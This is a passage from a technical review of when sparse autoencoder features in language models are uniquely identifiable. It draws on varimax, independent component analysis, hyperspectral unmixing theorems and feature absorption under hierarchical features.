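The excess kurtosis of y is therefore κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). It falls from κ at 0 degrees to about 0.63κ at 30 degrees and κ/2 at 45 degrees, and the second rotated axis has the same value. The rotated axes are still uncorrelated, so a correlation matrix cannot distinguish them from the original ones, but a measure of kurtosis can. If κ is zero, the kurtosis is zero at every angle and cannot identify the original axes. If κ is negative, as it is for evenly spread values, the maximum is at 45 degrees, so varimax would choose the rotation farthest from the original axes. This is why Rohe and Zeng require heavy tails rather than just any departure from the Gaussian.

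Sparse factors meet this requirement. Rohe and Zeng proved that a variable with a finite fourth moment is leptokurtic if it is sometimes nonzero but is zero more than five-sixths of the time. An on-off factor active on 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of about 95. Thurstone was in effect checking the condition under which the data determine the rotation when he looked for zeros.

Their method centers the data, computes the leading principal components (the uncorrelated directions with the most variance), and rotates these with varimax. If the factors are independent, the principal components contain the true factor scores, apart from an unknown rotation that varimax undoes. Rohe and Zeng proved that the estimated scores converge to the true ones, up to order and sign, as the data grow, even if the data are noisy. They applied the method to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, with a column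 for each of 102,660 words. Plots of eight principal components showed slanted streaks, and varimax aligned them with the axes.

This theorem is about scores, while Thurstone's rules are about loadings. Rohe and Zeng also derive the same result for loadings that meet the same conditions. The version for scores is the relevant one for sparse autoencoders because their codes are sparse, but their directions need not be.

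The theorem assumes the computer has found the highest possible value of the criterion. Bing and colleagues note that varimax has many local solutions and that no existing algorithm for it has a guarantee. They propose finding one axis at a time and prove that this works from a suitable starting point.

The data must also be plentiful. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, studied k independent factors without noise. Up to a constant factor, varimax recovers the rotation if the number of samples n is at least

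max( k log n / κ², k² log² n / κ ).

As the factors' distribution approaches a Gaussian, κ goes to zero and both terms grow without limit. Ignoring the logarithms, reducing κ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10. Even with heavy-tailed factors, varimax fails if n is below the order of k². The activation vectors of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, have 768 dimensions, and for 768 factors k² is about 590,000.

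### Independent component analysis

Engineers later met the same problem when separating mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. Their method, independent component analysis (ICA), uses the model X = AS with as many sources as channels and usually no noise. Comon proved in 1994 that the mixing is unique up to order and scale if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. A typical algorithm centers the data, whitens them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates look least Gaussian. According to Bing and colleagues, FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, closely resembles varimax when it uses kurtosis. Psychologists had therefore been using a form of ICA for decades before Comon's theorem.

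Full independence is a strong assumption, and later work has relaxed it. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) shows that certain patterns of zeros in the higher moments are enough to fix the rotation, which allows, for instance, sources whose variances fluctuate together. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that the sources need only be pairwise mean independent, which means that knowing the value of one source doesn't change the expected value of another. Under this weaker assumption, however, kurtosis determines the rotation only if all the sources have different fourth cumulants (the excess kurtosis, for sources of variance one). The paper also proves that if mean independence fails in one direction for a single pair of sources, the higher cumulants generally no longer determine the mixing.

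### Correlated and overcomplete features

Sparsity provides a statistical basis for choosing some axes over others in a sparse autoencoder. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and each is either off or active with strength 1. If the sparsity penalty sums absolute values, an input with one active feature adds 1 to the penalty on the true axes and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 on axes rotated by 45 degrees. The penalty therefore favors the true axes as long as the features are mostly active alone.

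If both features are active, however, the penalty is 2 with the true axes and only 1.41 with the turned axes, because the input lies exactly on one of the turned axes. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, the true axes have the lower average penalty only when both features are active together on less than about 5.9% of inputs. This toy calculation compares just two sets of axes, but it shows how correlated features could make an SAE learn the wrong axes.

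ICA and varimax are stricter on this point because their components are uncorrelated by construction. If the two features are active together on 5% of inputs, instead of the 1% expected by chance, their correlation is 0.44, and no rotation of the whitened data can return both exactly. Features in a language model are very likely to be correlated. For example, a feature for Python code and one for indentation would often be active on the same tokens. In the extreme case, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

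Rohe and Zeng's theorem also requires that there be no more factors than dimensions. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, worked out exactly when ICA is identifiable with more sources than channels. One algorithm for this case, from *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019), handles at most p(p + 1)/2 sources in p dimensions. With 768 dimensions that is 295,296 sources, and many SAEs have far fewer features. The number of features may therefore be less of an obstacle than their correlations, although knowing all the directions would still not determine the codes.

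Exact zeros can also give uniqueness without assuming that the hidden variables are independent. In one setting that Zhou and Klindt study, these variables can have any joint distribution as long as only a few are active at once. If their true projection satisfies the spark condition, the learned one does too, so each representation has only one sufficiently sparse code. Nelson and colleagues' conditions for SAEs also allow correlated latents, but not pairs that always occur together. These results require strict limits on the number of active features, whereas using kurtosis requires only heavy tails.

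### Rotations of language-model activations

Researchers rotated word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, before they rotated the activations of large language models. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes how Park and colleagues applied a family of rotations from factor analysis and tested whether people could spot a word that didn't belong among an axis's top words. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) reports that ICA axes in 300-dimensional embeddings have readable meanings. For example, "ferrari" scores high on both an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things.

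De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the coordinates of 12 language models are already the right axes. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, and measured the correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every pair of models. They also compared the axes with linguistic labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A rotation fitted to these labels did far better than the original axes, and a single rotation worked about as well across all 16 tasks as a separate one for each. So a good rotation for these features exists, but de Varda and colleagues needed the labels to find it.

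McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that separately trained copies of a small transformer have internal coordinates that differ by an almost uniformly random rotation. This suggests that any preference for the original axes is slight, like the one de Varda and colleagues measured. In nine copies of Pythia-70m, one fitted rotation per pair was enough to transfer an SAE dictionary from one copy to another. That doesn't show that the dictionary has the right directions, because any other dictionary that fits the first copy would also fit the second after the same rotation.

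Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, looked for the axes without using labels by applying FastICA to a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Random directions had an excess kurtosis near zero, SAE decoder directions had higher values, and ICA directions had the highest. The near-zero value for random directions fits the arithmetic above, since an axis that mixes m independent features equally has an excess kurtosis of only κ/m. The difference between ICA and SAEs is weaker evidence, because ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions and the comparison used projections onto the decoder directions instead of the SAE latents' sparse activations.

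Finding the rotation was difficult. On the raw activations of GPT-2 Small, FastICA met its standard stopping rule in only two of 12 layers. Scaling every activation vector to length one raised the number of layers to eight, and ignoring the slowest 5% of components raised it to ten. For the remaining layers, Liu and Han reduced the number of components.

Many of the resulting components were interpretable. Annotators labeled 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 of them with high confidence, and a second expert fully supported 121 of those 127 labels. The audit covered only ICA components, so it does not compare them with random directions or SAE latents. Components with the highest kurtosis tended to need little context, such as one for the word "after," while components that tracked longer passages had lower kurtosis.

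A benchmark gives more direct evidence that the rotation matters. Liu and Han trained classifiers that could use only a few components. Classifiers using ICA components did about as well as those using SAE latents and better than those using principal components. ICA components are a rotation of the whitened principal components, so when both methods keep all the dimensions, ICA's advantage comes from the choice of axes.

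ICA and SAEs only partly agree on those axes. Liu and Han compared each ICA component with the closest decoder direction in a public SAE. Among the audited components, the typical cosine similarity was about 0.43 (an angle of roughly 65 degrees), and the best matches reached about 0.7. Some disagreement is unavoidable because ICA components must be uncorrelated and cannot outnumber the dimensions, while SAE features have neither restriction.

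## Satellite images with no pure pixels

Factor analysis and ICA use the statistics of the factors to find the right axes. Remote-sensing researchers can use geometry instead, because each material's share of a pixel is nonnegative and the shares add up to one.

### Endmembers as corners

Like the chemists' pure spectra, N endmembers are the corners of a simplex that contains all the data. Once these corners are found, a pixel's position in the simplex determines its share of each endmember.

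This is easy if each material has a pure pixel, one that contains nothing else. The corners are then among the data, and an algorithm such as N-FINDR searches for the N pixels that span the largest simplex. Researchers who work on NMF call the pure-pixel assumption separability.

Hyperspectral images often lack pure pixels. *Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* (Borsoi, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2020) explains that a hyperspectral camera divides light into hundreds of bands, so each pixel must cover a large area to collect enough light. If no pixel contains only a given material, that material's corner lies outside the data, and a method that picks corners from the data returns a mixture instead.

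In the 1990s Craig proposed to look for the smallest simplex that encloses all the pixels. For corners b₁, …, b_N, its volume is

√det(BᵀB) / (N − 1)!,

where the columns of B are the differences between each of the first N − 1 corners and the last. Simulations suggested that this criterion often finds the true endmembers without pure pixels, but for a long time there was little theory to explain why. Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026), in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, still refer to "Craig's belief."

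### How pure the pixels must be

For two materials, the simplex is an interval. In the chemists' two-channel example, the smallest interval that encloses the mixtures runs from 0.32 to 0.68, while the true spectra are at 0.2 and 0.8. *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2014) proved that with two materials the criterion succeeds only if the data contain a pure pixel of each, but that with three or more it can succeed without pure pixels.

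Their theorems use two measures of purity. The purity of a pixel with shares a₁, …, a_N is

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + … + a_N²),

which is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√N for an even mixture. With three materials, shares of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) have a purity of 0.82, and shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have a purity of 0.62. The best purity, ρ, is the highest purity of any pixel in the image. The uniform purity, γ, is the largest number r, up to 1, such that weighted averages of the pixels' shares cover every possible mixture with a purity of at most r. One pure pixel is enough to make ρ equal to 1, but γ is high only if the pixels spread toward every corner.

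Assume that there is no noise, that N is known and at least 3, and that the endmembers are linearly independent. Lin and colleagues proved that

- the smallest simplex can be unique and have the true corners only if ρ > 1/√(N − 1);
- it is certain to be unique and have the true corners if γ > 1/√(N − 1).

The endmembers' spectra don't matter here beyond being linearly independent. Only the shares do.

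For N = 3 the threshold is 0.707, the purity of a half-and-half mixture of two materials. The mixtures with this purity form a circle that touches each side of the triangle at its midpoint. If all the pixels lie inside this circle, we can rotate the triangle around its center and it will still contain them. Rotation doesn't change its area, so the true triangle cannot be the only smallest one that contains all the pixels.

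The gap between the two conditions matters in practice. Each scene in this invented example has six pixels, one for each order of the listed shares:

| Shares | Best purity | Uniform purity | Smallest triangle correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.67 | No |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.72 | 0.66 | No |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.82 | 0.81 | Yes |

The purest pixels in the second and fourth scenes are equally pure, but only the fourth scene has pixels that lack a material entirely. In the second scene, every pixel contains at least 5% of each material, so we can move all three sides of the triangle inward and still enclose the data in a triangle with 72% of the true area. In the fourth scene, the pixels that lack a material lie on the sides of the triangle, so moving any side inward would leave some of them outside.

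Zeros alone are not enough either. In the third scene, no material exceeds 60% of any pixel, and an upside-down triangle with its sides at that limit encloses the data with 64% of the true triangle's area. With a limit of two-thirds, the two triangles would have equal areas. This agrees with a result by Lin and colleagues about pixels that contain only two materials. Suppose every pair of materials has two such pixels, each dominated by a different one of the two. With three materials in the scene, this is enough if the larger share always exceeds two-thirds. With four or more, any majority is enough.

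### The sufficiently scattered condition

Work on NMF states the requirement in a form that doesn't need shares to add up to one. Consider all nonnegative vectors h for which

h₁ + … + h_N ≥ √(N − 1) ‖h‖.

They form a cone that just touches each side of the nonnegative region. The rows of A are sufficiently scattered if their nonnegative combinations cover this cone and no rotation or reflection of the axes, apart from reordering them, keeps every row nonnegative. When the rows add up to one, the cone becomes the circle from the triangle example, or a sphere in higher dimensions. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) shows that for N ≥ 3 the condition is then equivalent to γ > 1/√(N − 1). The condition also requires each component to be absent from at least N − 1 samples.

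Computing γ is NP-hard in general, even when all the shares are known. Barbarino and colleagues describe a faster test that checks whether the data surround a few specific points. A failed test rules out a given level of uniform purity, but the test can't confirm that level.

A harder problem is that the condition concerns the true shares, which the analyst doesn't know. Suppose a scene has only three pixels, with the shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in different orders. The smallest triangle that contains them has the pixels as its corners. In this solution all three pixels are pure, so the estimated shares meet the condition even though the corners are wrong. Checking the estimated shares can therefore prove that a solution is the only smallest simplex, but not that the true simplex is the smallest.

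Noise makes the requirement stricter. At any noise level, however low, some data meet the sufficiently scattered condition but have a smallest simplex far from the true one. Barbarino and colleagues therefore require a uniform purity of at least 1/p for some p below √(N − 1). If ε is the largest error in any pixel and σ is the smallest singular value of the endmember matrix S, they prove that the error in the endmembers is at most

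C ‖S‖ √( ε N^(7/2) p² / (σ q² min(q² − 1, 1)) ), with q² = N − p²,

where C is a constant. The theorem applies only below a noise limit, which goes to zero as p approaches √(N − 1). The limit is also proportional to σ, which is small when some endmembers are nearly combinations of others, and it contains a factor of 1/N^(9/2). Going from 3 to 30 components shrinks that factor about 32,000 times. These are worst-case bounds, so typical data may tolerate much more noise.

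Vu Thanh and Gillis show that their minimum-volume method can distort spectra in real images. The method balances the fitting error against the volume, and a constant λ sets the weight of the volume. The Samson image contains mostly water, soil and trees. Water reflects little light, so the method can reduce the volume by distorting the water spectrum without adding much fitting error. With λ = 1, the estimated water spectrum was zero in 24 bands, though water reflects some light in all of them. In another image, one endmember was zero in every band at λ = 50. The penalty in SAE training might put weak features at a similar risk, since losing them adds little reconstruction error.

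### Autoencoders with one unit per endmember

Remote-sensing researchers have also used sparse autoencoders for unmixing. *Stacked Nonnegative Sparse Autoencoders for Robust Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Su, Marinoni and colleagues, 2018) uses one hidden unit for each endmember. The unit's activation is the material's share of the pixel, and its output weights are the material's spectrum. The usual constraints on the shares apply, and the training objective penalizes the volume of the simplex. A separate group of autoencoders first removes outliers, because a pixel far from the others looks like a corner of the simplex.

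Su and colleagues tested the method on simulated images with a maximum purity of 0.8, where it found more accurate endmembers than three standard methods. They also tested it on an image of a mining site in Cuprite, Nevada, using 12 endmembers and 188 bands, and compared the results with library spectra. In *NMF-SAE*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built the encoder and decoder from the repeated update steps of a sparse NMF algorithm.

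The simplex theorems require the endmembers to be linearly independent. They easily can be with 12 hidden units and 188 bands, but the directions of an overcomplete SAE cannot, because there are more of them than dimensions.

### Few active features in place of pure pixels

In a language model, the equivalent of a pure pixel is an input on which only one feature is active. Cui, Zhang and colleagues proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that an SAE can recover the true feature directions when such inputs dominate. They assume that each feature is independently zero with probability S, and that the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Their SAE has no offsets and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. As S approaches 1, almost every input with any active features has exactly one. In that limit,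 if no two directions have a positive inner product, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error has exactly the true directions.

If only one feature is active, the encoder returns the right value for its latent. Its direction's inner products with all the others are zero or negative, so ReLU sets the other latents to zero. If several features are active, they interfere. Cui and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features are lost.

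Working SAEs are far from this limit, since they commonly have tens of latents active on each token. If 4,096 independent features were each active on one input in 128, then 32 would be active on average, and the chance that exactly one was active would be less than one in a trillion. The assumption about inner products also fails for a dictionary of 4,096 features in GPT-2 Small. In d dimensions, there can be at most 2d directions with no positive inner product between any two, and GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so the maximum is 1,536.

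The geometry of Lin and colleagues suggests that pure inputs may not be necessary. Suppose N features have linearly independent directions, every input has k equally strong active features, and every combination of k features occurs. If we scale each code to add up to one, every active share is 1/k. The weighted averages of these codes then cover every mixture in which no share exceeds 1/k. This region contains more than the critical sphere as long as 1/k is greater than 2/N, so the codes are sufficiently scattered if

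k < N/2.

With 768 features, up to 383 could be active at once. This limit is derived for an idealized case, since real features have unequal strengths and many combinations never occur. But it shows that features can be recovered without pure inputs if the codes contain enough varied zeros. A lack of pure inputs would still be a problem for archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from averages of data points.

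Overcompleteness is a more serious obstacle because a simplex in 768 dimensions has at most 769 corners, so 4,096 directions cannot be the corners of one. det(BᵀB) is also zero for any set of more than 769 points, so Craig's criterion, which minimizes it, cannot distinguish between such sets. Overcomplete dictionaries need separate conditions based on sparsity instead of volume.

The missing sum-to-one rule is another difficulty. Barbarino and colleagues mention an alternative that fixes each component's total over all samples. Vu Thanh and Gillis warn that this often destroys identifiability when some components are much more common than others. Features in a language model very likely differ this much in frequency, since one may be active on most sentences and another only on a rare surname.

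### A condition for directions with negative entries

Negative entries in the dictionary are less of a problem here than for the chemists. Barbarino and colleagues don't require nonnegative endmembers, because minimizing the volume stops the simplex from growing. Their theorem therefore covers semi-nonnegative factorization, but only with the sum-to-one rule.

*Convex Efficient Coding* drops that rule and gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It is probably the closest existing match to an SAE with signed directions. The autoencoder in this theorem computes

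z = W_in x + b_in, x = W_out z + b_out,

with all activations z nonnegative and no reconstruction error. Among all such autoencoders, training selects the one with the lowest average ‖z‖² plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The question is when each hidden unit follows only one of the sources that generated the data.

Let G be the table of inner products between the true directions and Σ the covariance matrix of the sources. For source j, let v_j be its variance and m_j the distance from its mean to the nearer of its two extremes. The condition uses the matrix

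F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ,

where D is diagonal and

D_jj² = (v_j + m_j² + λ(G⁻¹)_jj) / (λG_jj).

After we subtract the means, the weighted averages of the source values must cover the ellipsoid xᵀF⁻¹x = 1, and the boundaries may touch only along the sources' own axes. Substituting D into F reduces the diagonal entries of F to m_j², so the ellipsoid always extends m_j in the direction of source j. Correlations between sources and angles between their directions change its tilt.

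For two uncorrelated sources that range from −1 to 1 and have perpendicular directions of length one, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 1. If the sources vary independently and evenly, their values fill a square that contains the circle and touches it at four points on the axes, and the autoencoder recovers the sources. If only one source is nonzero at a time, the values form a diamond that doesn't contain the circle, and the autoencoder does better by mixing the sources.

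So inputs with a single active source can prevent recovery here, whereas in unmixing they guarantee it. This is because the autoencoder has no ReLU and must represent positive and negative values of a source on one scale. An SAE could use two latents, one for each sign. The theorem also assumes linearly independent directions and a penalty on squared activations, which doesn't favor zeros the way an SAE's penalty does. *Convex Efficient Coding* suggests that similar ideas may extend to dictionary learning, but that extension doesn't exist yet.

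Unlike in the theorem of Lin and colleagues, the angles between the directions affect whether the autoencoder separates the sources. They can make it mix sources that it would separate if the directions were perpendicular, or separate sources that it would otherwise mix.

### Materials without a single spectrum

All these theorems assume that a component has one fixed profile. In real images, the spectrum of a single material varies from pixel to pixel. Borsoi and colleagues divide the causes into the atmosphere, lighting and terrain, and changes in the material itself, such as differences in growing conditions between plants of one species. The most general model gives every pixel its own endmember matrix,

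y_n = M_n a_n + e_n,

where y_n is the spectrum of pixel n, a_n holds its shares and e_n is noise. Without further restrictions this model can fit anything. Ignoring the variation, on the other hand, leads to wrong shares and to too many endmembers per pixel. Common remedies include using several example spectra for each material and estimating the endmembers separately in small areas. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Hyperspectral Unmixing using a Structured Linear Mixing Model with Additive Spectral Variability* (2026).

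In a network, the equivalent of a variable spectrum is a concept that occupies a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B for days of the week, colors, ages and temperatures. The shapes affect the model's output, since moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers.

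An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the whole curve, with the same latents active everywhere on it, or each latent can cover a short stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. If an SAE tiles a circle with only one latent active at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave an average squared error of 5.0%, and 16 leave 1.3%. More latents keep improving the fit, so one concept can use up many of them, the same error as using too many endmembers for one material. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) points out that an SAE may do this and leave fewer latents for rarer features.

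Tiling also makes the dictionary ambiguous, because rotating all eight directions by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may be why separate training runs find different latents. If so, the runs could find the same circle without sharing any of the directions on it, and comparing latents one by one would not reveal the shared circle.

In a test with known shapes in 128 dimensions, SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. When more latents were active, many of them were redundant for each point. A statistical model of which latents tend to be active together or exclude one another could still sort them into the correct groups. Some unmixing methods similarly extract many spectra from an image and cluster them by material.

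### Materials that interact

The linear model also fails when light bounces between materials, as it does between the soil and the leaves in a forest. Dobigeon, Tourneret and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images*, review models that add a term for each pair of materials:

y = Σ a_i m_i + Σ β_ij (m_i ⊙ m_j) + noise.

Here m_i is the spectrum of material i, ⊙ multiplies two spectra band by band, and β_ij sets the strength of the interaction. One version treats each product as a "virtual endmember" with its own share, which turns three materials into six components. This makes the model linear again, but an analyst who doesn't know about the interactions would count three materials too many.

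The smaller simplex can remain in some cases. If β_ij is proportional to the product of the two shares, a pure pixel has no interactions, and Dobigeon and colleagues show in simulated data that the true endmembers remain corners. Methods that look for pure pixels may then still work if the interactions are weak. If β_ij can vary freely, the true endmembers need not remain corners.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model representing "Starbucks," which means more than "star" plus "coffee." A standard SAE can either activate the latents for "star" and "coffee," which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions a star and coffee, or use a separate latent for the company. Like a virtual endmember, the separate latent improves the fit but hides the connection to "star" and "coffee."

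PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds products of two or three activations to the decoder. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has more than eight million pairs, so the pairs share a small number of interaction directions, typically 64. In tests on four language models, classifiers scored about 8% higher on average with PolySAE's latents than with standard SAE latents, and reconstruction error was similar. The strength of an interaction barely correlated with how often the two latents were active together (0.06), so the products capture more than co-occurrence. Changing activations along the interaction directions also moved the models' outputs toward the combined meaning.

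These results support including interactions, but they don't show that the learned interactions are unique. PolySAE first projects the code onto perpendicular directions, and Koromilas and colleagues write that this removes rotational ambiguity. Perpendicularity alone cannot remove it, because perpendicular directions stay perpendicular when we rotate them, as in factor analysis. The squares and cubes of the projected values can restrict the rotation, but a separate proof is needed to show that they determine it.

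## Features that are active only when another feature is active

Language models very likely have hierarchical features. A text about dogs is also about animals, so a feature for dogs would be active only where a feature for animals is active. A short theorem about NMF rules out a unique decomposition in such cases. It applies to sparse autoencoders more directly than the theorems about rotations and simplexes, because it doesn't require linearly independent directions or shares that add up to one.

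### One support inside another

The support of a component is the set of inputs on which it is active. Gillis and Rajkó give a proof of the theorem that an exact NMF is identifiable only if no column of A has a support that contains the support of another column. The same must hold for the rows of S.

To see why, suppose that component 1 is active wherever component 2 is. Subtract a small multiple of column a₂ from column a₁, and add the same multiple of profile s₁ to profile s₂:

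a₁′ = a₁ − εa₂, s₂′ = s₂ + εs₁.

Apart from scale, this is Laursen and Hobolth's step for mixing two profiles, so the product stays the same. If ε is small enough, a₁′ has no negative entries, because a₁ is positive wherever we subtract something. The new profile s₂′ is also nonnegative, because it is a sum of nonnegative profiles. The result is a second valid factorization that differs from the first in more than order and scale.

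With only two components, the condition is also sufficient. It requires each compound to occur in a sample that lacks the other and to absorb on a channel where the other doesn't, which made the answer unique in the chemists' two-channel example. The condition is not sufficient with three or more components. The scene with shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 meets it, but the smallest triangle around its pixels is the wrong one.

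### Animals and dogs

Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" with perpendicular directions a and d, both of length one. A cat produces the activation vector a, and a dog produces a + d. An SAE with the directions a and d assigns the code (1, 0) to the cat and (1, 1) to the dog. The support of "animal" contains the support of "dog," so we can apply the construction from the proof:

| ε | Second direction | Code for the dog | L1 cost of the dog |
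|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | (1, 1) | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | d + 0.5a | (0.5, 1) | 1.62 |
| 1 | d + a | (0, 1) | 1.41 |

The last column is the sum of the activations after we rescale the second direction to length one. This sum is 1 − ε + √(1 + ε²), which decreases as ε increases to 1. Above 1, the first activation would be negative.

At ε = 1, the cat has the code (1, 0) and the dog has (0, 1), so the two inputs use two activations instead of three. But the latent we would label "animal" is inactive on dogs.

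The argument requires only that the codes be nonnegative, so it still holds when an SAE's directions have negative entries. It also holds for an overcomplete dictionary, since the other latents keep their values, and for an imperfect reconstruction, since the product AS stays the same. This application of the NMF theorem to SAEs is a new derivation, but interpretability researchers have independently found the same algebra.

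Signed directions widen the range of solutions, because ε can be negative. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the identity in this form, subtracting part of the general feature's direction from the specific one and raising the general feature's activation. With spectra, the nonnegativity constraint would eventually prevent this. With an SAE, only the L1 penalty discourages it, since the penalty for the dog would be 2.62 at ε = −0.5. Peng and colleagues point out that these alternatives leave each latent active on the same inputs. In the example, this holds for every ε below 1, and at ε = 1 the "animal" latent is no longer active on dogs.

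### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this pattern in SAEs and named it feature absorption (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). A latent that seems to track a general feature is inactive on some inputs that have the feature, and a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction instead.

Chanin and colleagues first produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular feature directions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one of the 5% features active only when the 25% feature was active, without changing how often it occurred. For the rarer feature, the SAE learned the sum of the two directions, and the latent for the common feature became inactive whenever the rarer one was present. The SAE still recovered the other two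 features.

They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss. In the notation of the example, their encoder uses the vectors a − δd and d, and their decoder uses a and d + δa, where δ has the role of ε. This encoder computes the code (1 − δ, 1) for a dog in a single pass, and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. If a dog occurs with probability p and another animal with probability q, the average L1 cost is

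p(2 − δ) + q,

which is lowest at δ = 1. The proof doesn't rescale the directions to length one, so the cost of a dog falls to 1 rather than 1.41. With the frequencies of the toy model (p = 0.05 and q = 0.20), full absorption lowers the average cost from 0.30 to 0.25, or to 0.27 with rescaling.

Further toy experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. In one, the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time. Exact reallocation is then impossible, because it would require a negative code on those exceptions. The SAE still learned a partial version, in which the common feature's latent dropped to 0.67 when both features were present. Apparently, the lower penalty outweighed the small errors on rare inputs. A type of TopK SAE also showed absorption. It has no L1 penalty, but each activation that absorption saves can be used for another feature.

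Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real language models using the first letters of words, for which the right answers are known. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples, to find the direction for "starts with S" in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. One latent in a public SAE seemed to track the same property. It was active on most of the S words they tried, but not on "short," where a latent specific to that word was active instead.

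The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the first letter. This had little effect once the probe's direction was removed from the latent, so the model was relying on the "starts with S" component that the latent had absorbed.

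Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. Spelling is also a narrow test, so the rates may be different for features such as deception.

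### How the sparsity penalty chooses

Chemists encounter the same ambiguity. Gillis and Rajkó give the example of a reaction in which compound X turns into Y and Y turns into Z. Only X is present at the start, and in theory some of it always remains. The support of X therefore contains the supports of Y and Z, and the theorem rules out a fully unique answer. All the valid answers fit the data equally well, so a chemist who computes the area of feasible solutions sees a range that includes the true profiles.

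Among the solutions that fit equally well, an SAE's sparsity penalty favors the misleading one at the end of the range. Absorption narrows the angle between the two directions from 90 to 45 degrees, and the two-channel example had the same bias toward narrow angles. Separate training runs could all produce this result, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Dorrell (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. In dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. In the proof, the negative of the cosine similarity between two features' directions must lie within the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. These values are measured from the latent's mean, in units of the distance between its mean and its minimum. When "animal" is off,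 "dog" is always at its minimum, so the range is the single value −1 and the two directions would have to be identical.

Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE did have violations on data unlike its training data (French and German Wikipedia and computer code), and these violations tended to be hierarchical. Finding no hierarchy among an SAE's latents is therefore not evidence that the network has no hierarchy.

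We cannot prove from the activations alone that absorption is an error either. A network that really used a for "animal other than a dog" and a + d for "dog" would produce the same vectors. The argument against the absorbed answer depends on outside evidence, such as the probe and the intervention on "short."

Some researchers use the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which specific features disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this pays off. Suppose k specific features are active together, each with a part of length α that is perpendicular to the shared direction and to the other parts. If every active latent costs λ, using only the shared direction costs λ plus an error of α²k, while using all the specific directions costs λk. The shared direction alone is cheaper if

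λ > α²k/(k − 1).

It never gives a lower penalty when only one specific feature is active. In the example, the penalty would therefore stop the "animal" latent from activating on dogs but would not remove the "dog" latent. Trained TopK SAEs changed strategy close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings.

### Nested sparse autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to protect general features. They arrange the latents in nested groups, like Russian dolls. The smallest group must reconstruct the input on its own, then the next larger group must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors,

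Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

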